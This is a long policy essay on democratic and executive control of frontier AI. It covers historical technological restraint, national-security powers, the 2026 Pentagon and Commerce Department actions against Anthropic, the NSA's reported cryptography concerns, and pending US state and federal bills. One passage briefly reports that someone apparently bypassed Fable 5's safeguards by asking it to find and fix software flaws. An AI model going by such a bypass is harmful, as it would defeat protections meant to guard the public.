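Governments have more control over AI than they had over encryption. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity*. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't switch off other people's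 copies. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could also lose the option of restraint as AI chips spread to more countries and researchers find efficient ways to train models across scattered sites.

### What studies of restraint conclude

Technologies that people could profitably develop but don't are easy to overlook. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collects examples to show that slowing a technology is not a radical idea. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even without a treaty against it. Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks in hindsight. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

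Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has studied what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three cases the group has investigated, with very rough estimates of what was given up. Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Countries that restricted nuclear power gave up perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group estimates that doing without these trials during the Covid pandemic cost trillions of dollars and led to at least 100,000 deaths.

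Korzekwa (2023) reports in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that social norms seem to have been most powerful when enforceable rules backed them up. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well. And restricting the use of a technology can slow its development. When countries built fewer nuclear power stations, for example, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

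Korzekwa questions how much the cases prove. Society would have gained from earlier Covid vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have made much more money, so the companies may not have been very tempted. AI companies can expect to keep more of the value they create. The standard of success may also need to be higher for AI, because a single system might endanger the whole world, while the danger from nuclear power stations grows roughly in proportion to their number.

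Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, focuses more on technologies with strategic uses. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Cost or technical doubt explains some of these decisions, but others owed more to bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments or public pressure.

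Maas does not think AI will be easy to restrain. States found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time, had uncertain benefits and earned nothing during development, especially when one institution controlled the work. AI companies, by contrast, sell each generation of models while they build the next, and many organisations compete to develop AI.

The collections show that restraint happens, but they can't show how often, because the researchers looked for technologies that people held back from. Nobody has made a matching count of strategic technologies that governments wanted and built.

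### Do states give up only what they did not want?

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still argue that the states gave up little they valued. Grace concedes that biological and nuclear weapons may be limited partly because they aren't very useful. Nixon gave up biological weapons when the US already had nuclear weapons, and Congress gave up an airliner that the armed forces did not want.

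The reply is partly right, but it assumes that a state has one set of wishes. The Joint Chiefs wanted biological weapons, Nixon wanted the SST, and the intelligence agencies wanted controls on encryption, and all of them lost. A government's position is often the result of a political fight, and voters, legislators and scientists can affect who wins.

The sceptic's argument is also circular if its only evidence that a state didn't want a technology is that the state gave it up, because no case could then count against the argument. Maas points out that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable, even when officials at the time took it seriously. A fair test has to use evidence from before the decision, such as budgets and private advice. By that test, the executive badly wanted the SST, while the military valued biological weapons but could replace them.

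A narrower version of the objection still holds. Public pressure did not, in any of these cases, make a government give up a technology that its leaders considered decisive for national security, could not replace and expected a rival to build. The Soviet biological programme also supports the sceptic, because Moscow wanted the weapons and cheated to keep them. If American and Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence as decisive, there is no close precedent for voters stopping them.

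But leaders' views of a technology's value can change. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, it is useless to them and not worth building. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly defends American restraint by arguing that it would benefit the United States, regardless of its effect on adversaries. Nixon's advisers made a similar argument about biological weapons. But they could compare those weapons with others they already had, while officials judging superintelligence would have to rely on forecasts that experts dispute.

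The table roughly rates each historical case, including the nuclear ones. Military value means the value that the government facing the limit saw in the weapon or activity or, for encryption, in the controls. Ease of checking means how easily others could tell whether a government or company was complying. Some limits were adopted without visible harm or easy checking. Sweden gave up on building a nuclear bomb even though nuclear weapons had hurt no Swedes, and the United States gave up biological weapons even though nobody could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

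| Case | Perceived military value | Visible harm to citizens | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Low at home | Hard | No agreement |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Medium, since tests could move underground | High | Easy | Ban, but arsenals grew |
| MX desert shelters, 1981 | Disputed | High locally | Easy | Shelters cancelled, missile kept |
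| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | High | Low | Mixed | No freeze |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Medium | Low | Feasible with inspectors | Both sides destroyed them |
| Swedish bomb, 1950s and 1960s | Medium | Low | Moderate | Abandoned |
| New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships, 1980s | Medium, for the alliance | Low | Hard | Ban still in force |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1972 | Low in the White House, high in Moscow | Low | Hard | US renunciation, Soviet cheating |
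| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | None | Medium | Easy | Congress ended funding |
| Encryption controls, 1990s | High for intelligence agencies | Medium, through lost privacy and sales | Hard | Government dropped most controls |

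## How does national-security status move decisions away from voters?

American officials lost the fight over encryption in the 1990s even though they invoked national security throughout. They often get their way when they invoke it, partly because a security claim changes who decides as well as which arguments count.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this process securitization. A speaker with some authority declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, conscription or rule by decree. A false alarm has the same political effect as a true one if people believe it. Wæver, who introduced the term, generally preferred to return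 issues to ordinary politics, where opponents have time to object.

Critics of the theory complain that it is vague about who the audience is. If the audience is the public, nobody has fully securitized the AI race, because many Americans would accept stricter rules even if those rules somewhat reduced their country's lead. But the people who have to accept the claim may be a few judges, committee chairs or company executives. Sometimes officials don't need to persuade anyone new, because Congress gave them the necessary powers in an earlier emergency. Officials relied mostly on such powers when they intervened in AI in 2026.

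In AI policy, the declared threat can be China's progress or AI itself. Declaring either one a threat can shift power to the executive, so campaigners who compare AI to nuclear war may get a limit on AI that officials design and run in secret.

### Secrecy, emergency powers and the courts

Classification takes facts out of public debate. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials may classify information if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. Congress made information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment it exists, but it has no such rule for AI. Even so, the executive decides what to classify and release, so it can publish the intelligence that supports its policy and withhold the rest.

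Emergency laws let a president act without a new vote in Congress. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. A president can use it to make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders, to allocate scarce materials, and to collect information about an industry. Congress has since widened the law's definition of national defence to include energy and critical infrastructure. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the law's information-gathering power to order AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could therefore use the law to monitor AI companies or to commandeer their products, although it is unclear whether he could make a company supply a product on terms it doesn't offer to any customer.

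Judges could check these powers, but they often defer to the executive on security because they lack its information and fear the consequences of a mistake. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed nothing important about the equipment.

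Deference has limits. A year before *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. Presidents have a stronger legal case when they can point to a statute, even an old one written with other dangers in mind.

### Exceptions written into law

Legislators can also exclude security from a law when they write it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". This exemption, in Article 2(3), covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. The European Parliament had little choice, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility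 of each Member State".

The Act exempts a system built "exclusively" for a defence ministry, however powerful it is. But a company that sells one model to both the public and an army must still follow the Act for its public sales, and a military system comes under the Act if the police start using it for ordinary law enforcement.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes defence even more broadly, stating that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. That condition is stronger than anything in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, though the treaty has no court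 to enforce it.

Legislators also delay AI rules for economic reasons. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties had been due in August 2026 and the rest a year later. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules to compete. The change went through a public legislative process, so voters who wanted the original dates can hold their representatives in the European Parliament responsible. They have no comparable vote on what a defence ministry does under the Act's national-security exemption.

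### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a national-security case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

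In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

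Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Congress passed one of them in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. That law defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services and terrorists.

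Two courts reached opposite results, one under each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Two days after writing the memorandum, its author emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

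The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential, refusing in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for it.

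Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

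The Pentagon can make a democratic argument for its position. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. A company that could veto lawful operations would be a guardian in Dahl's sense, and voters could not remove it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

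But "lawful" covers everything Congress has not prohibited, and Congress passed most surveillance law before modern AI existed. Congress could have settled the disagreement by legislating on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. Instead, a company and a government department argued over draft contract terms by private email, and the public learned about it mainly from press leaks and then from insults on social media.

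*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) gives reason to expect this struggle for control. It argues that governments depend on private experts for military AI but also want to control them, and that more control tends to make the experts less useful. Rapid technical change is a reason to leave companies alone, while competition with a rival state is a reason to control them more tightly. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect governments to impose strict rules with penalties. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic roughly fits this prediction, except that the Pentagon punished one company instead of applying a general rule. In this account, control moves from companies to the state's security institutions, without giving voters a larger role.

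### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department acted even more quickly in June, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic, but the letter gave no details of the security concern.

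Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would effectively halt new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order.

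The legal basis was export control. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so officials can use them to regulate access at home as well as abroad. Congress delegated this power to the executive in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and exempted most decisions under that law from the usual public notice requirements and the usual route to court review.

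The suspension lasted 18 days. After private negotiations, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to six senior officials on 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The senators also say that OpenAI limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration, so informal pressure may have restricted a second company's product.

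The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real. They objected to the process, which they called "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", and to the use of a rarely invoked authority. They asked which standards the administration applied, which laws it relied on, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal. Both the senators and Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law setting out the process. As members of the minority party, the senators could not force the administration to answer.

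The legislators trying to recover control from the executive made competition their main argument. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear overnight, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. Evidently, even they thought the race with China was their most persuasive reason.

### The NSA's request on code-breaking

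In December, the government was worried about research that AI companies had not released. Some weeks earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it.

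VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three of the companies alarmed the agency by telling officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

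The two companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). The evidence that the agency asked for a pause therefore comes from unnamed sources.

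Secrecy about the weaknesses is easy to defend, because criminals could exploit them before banks and governments replaced their encryption. Secrecy about how the government vets unreleased models is harder to defend. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks officials handled the encryption problem well. If he is right, the United States has had a form of licensing for frontier models that Congress never debated. An adversary would learn little from knowing that such a system exists, but voters need to know about it before they can ask what standards officials apply.

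### Restriction by officials and restriction by voters

The sceptical argument about limits is therefore partly wrong, because a government that considers AI strategically essential can still restrict it, even in a single evening. But voters had no direct part in the restrictions of 2026, and there is little reason to expect such restrictions to match what voters want.

Officials acted on their own concerns about foreign access, code-breaking and a supplier that would not accept their terms. They did not cap the training of more capable models. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon was trying to remove limits on the use of AI, including a limit on surveillance of the people who elect the government. Most voters favour compulsory safety standards, which would apply to every company.

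Executive controls and laws also end differently. Commerce officials lifted the June controls after talks that the public could not follow, and they could just as easily have kept the controls for a year. A law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and its opponents have to argue for repeal in public. This makes a law slower to correct when it is wrong, so the executive's speed is an advantage when a dangerous flaw appears overnight.

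Voters' consent to a president's use of national-security powers is remote. Defenders of the executive can reply that voters elected him and that Congress passed the laws he used, but the members of Congress who voted for the Defense Production Act were thinking about the war in Korea. Voters can punish a president for misusing such powers if they find out, but each has only one vote with which to judge everything he has done.

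Executive action could still make a democratic limit easier to adopt. A licensing law would need testers who understand frontier models, and the NSA is training some. But executive action could also weaken demand for a law if people come to believe that competent officials are already dealing with the danger out of public view. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

### How Congress has taken powers back

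Legislatures have recovered some security powers, even from the NSA. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. In response, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, which also revealed that the CIA had kept a shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders.

The Church Committee found that three telegraph companies had been secretly giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945, without warrants. This resembles the quiet cooperation between AI companies and the NSA. By the 1970s, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. After the committee's work, the House and Senate each created a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress required officials to get a warrant from a special court for most surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States.

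The NSA returned to mass collection after the attacks of September 2001, this time of records of Americans' telephone calls. Judges on the special court approved the programme in secret from 2006, and the public learned of it only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. Secrecy also made surveillance harder to challenge in court. Four months before the leak, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them.

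In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The act changed a phone-records programme that the intelligence agencies had defended as necessary against terrorism. Telephone companies would keep the records, and officials would need a court's approval to search them for a specific person or number.

These reforms are good examples of democratic control, but they were slow. The telegram programme ran for 30 years before Congress exposed it, and the collection of telephone records ran for almost 14 years before Congress ended it. Both reforms began with a leak. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a correction that takes a decade would come after the most important decisions. The telephone programme was also easy to give up. A government oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to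 the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and Congress left in place a separate programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, that the agencies valued much more.

Congress is better equipped now than it was in 1974. Its intelligence committees can demand the NSA's records on any models that officials have rejected, and several bills would put government testing of frontier AI into law. Timing also helped the 2015 reform a good deal. The law behind the telephone programme was about to expire, and its defenders needed a vote to keep any of it. Legislators could put similar expiry dates on powers over AI models. That would guarantee a vote but not a serious debate, and Congress has renewed or amended the Defense Production Act more than fifty times since 1950.

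## Have American legislatures and local governments limited frontier AI?

Congress has never passed a statute that limits frontier AI. The American laws on the subject come from the states, and they require developers to disclose information without restricting what they may build. Town and county councils have refused the industry more often than any legislature has, but only by rejecting proposed data centers.

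### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and intended uses when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

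New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on mostly the same companies. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Both states use revenue only to decide which developers count as "large", as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so a small laboratory that trained an enormous model would still have to publish a report. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which adds outside audits. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

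Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official stop a company from building or releasing a model. The laws mainly turn a company's promises into legal duties. If a developer's framework says it will halt training at a certain level of danger, the developer would break the law by continuing, unless it rewrote the framework first. But the fines are small: $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. However, transparency limits AI only if the reports are read by someone with the power to stop a model from being built or released.

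California may soon give someone the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which the state released on 18 November 2026, called for both powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations. They think states are now the best hope for fast action.

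A state cap on AI research would face a legal challenge. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. California can therefore probably set conditions on AI models sold to Californians. A cap on research that a company runs in a Texas data centre is harder to defend, because it restricts conduct in another state whether or not the company sells the result in California. California's best argument may be that many of the researchers work in the state.

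### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means replacing them with a federal rule or with no rule at all. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the clause to make federal broadband money conditional on states' compliance, because the original risked breaking a Senate rule that keeps non-budget matters out of such bills. The full Senate then removed the rewritten clause by 99 votes to 1.

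President Donald Trump tried another way to curb state AI laws in an executive order of December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt state rules. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the plan depended on courts striking the laws down, Congress overriding them or states giving in. Illinois passed its law about six months later.

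In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate AI's use. In return, the draft offered federal transparency rules and outside audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws.

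Safety advocates disagreed about whether to accept the trade. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the bill would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a better one would waste time. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its pre-emption did more harm than the rest did good. The disagreement is mostly about whether Congress would strengthen its rules later. If it didn't, pre-emption would keep the rules at their 2026 level while the models kept improving.

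Pre-emption also divided Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, calling it a "non-starter", and Byron Donalds, then the favourite for the Republican nomination for governor of Florida, said he disagreed with Trump about it. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would still have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also have overridden state laws. By 4 December none of the three leading proposals pre-empted stronger state laws. In eighteen months the main federal proposals had gone from blocking state AI laws for a decade to setting a minimum that states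 could exceed.

### The three federal bills of late 2026

Those proposals are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. None had become law by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

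| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| What officials can block | In the July version, development, release or internal use during an emergency | Release of any advanced model without approval | Release of models that look unacceptably dangerous, plus emergency halts |
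| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Only through emergency orders | None aimed directly at growth | Yes, on capabilities or on inputs |
| Known backing | A Democrat, in talks with a Republican | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The FRONTIER Act interferes least with companies in normal times. The July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. The auditor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Dahl argued that expertise cannot settle that kind of question, but the bill would leave it to a private firm that the developer hires.

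An auditor that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Unlike anything in the state laws, this power covers training. But it suits a sudden emergency better than steady growth in capabilities, because officials would have to prove every three months that disaster was still imminent.

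The July version also made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to give written reasons for suspending Fable 5 on those grounds and send them to Congress. Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

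Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is a full licensing requirement. Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI confirmed that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. A statute would give companies and voters published criteria for such decisions.

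The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would allow pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies state and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor.

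The bill's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, after the next presidential election. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano recently put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if development continues as it is. If he is roughly right, the bill's limits on growth could take effect too late.

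Government exemptions could also weaken these bills. The July FRONTIER Act excluded "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a model's contribution to a lawful Pentagon cyberattack would not count, however destructive the attack. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for frontier laboratories but does not address the government's own use of AI. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would still slow the armed forces somewhat, because they buy most of their frontier AI from those companies.

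None of the three bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. They lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require dozens of Republicans, and Maloy is so far the only one backing any of the three. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised one. A bill that Trump would sign probably has the best chance. He has resisted regulation for most of his term, but in June he signed an order setting up voluntary government testing, and a similar law would be a smaller concession for him than a cap on growth.

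### Where public support gets lost

Most Americans favour compulsory, independent safety standards for AI, even if they slow its development. The closest any legislature has come to enacting them is requiring companies to follow standards they write themselves. Stronger proposals failed at several stages.

Governors stopped or weakened two state bills that would have limited frontier AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut those models down, and barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. The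 Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then focused more on transparency and less on liability. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases as part of the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed before she signed the act.

Companies also influence the bills that reach a vote. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI because it could better protect America's lead. By June 2026 it accepted mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models but did not want the evaluators to be able to approve or block releases. Anthropic publicly calls for binding rules and has asked for an option to slow development. It circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER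 Act. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

Most AI bills in Congress never come to a vote. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

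A legislator who lets a popular AI bill die takes little risk, because few people base their vote on AI. AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation. Companies care a great deal about the same bill and can spend money to influence whether it passes.

### Money and the 2026 midterms

Much of that money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks in AI are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future opposes most state regulation and gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, though OpenAI says it does not direct the group. Public First favours safety rules and has Anthropic's backing.

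The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a New York legislator and ran for Congress in Manhattan. They spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose him. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis of federal records, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

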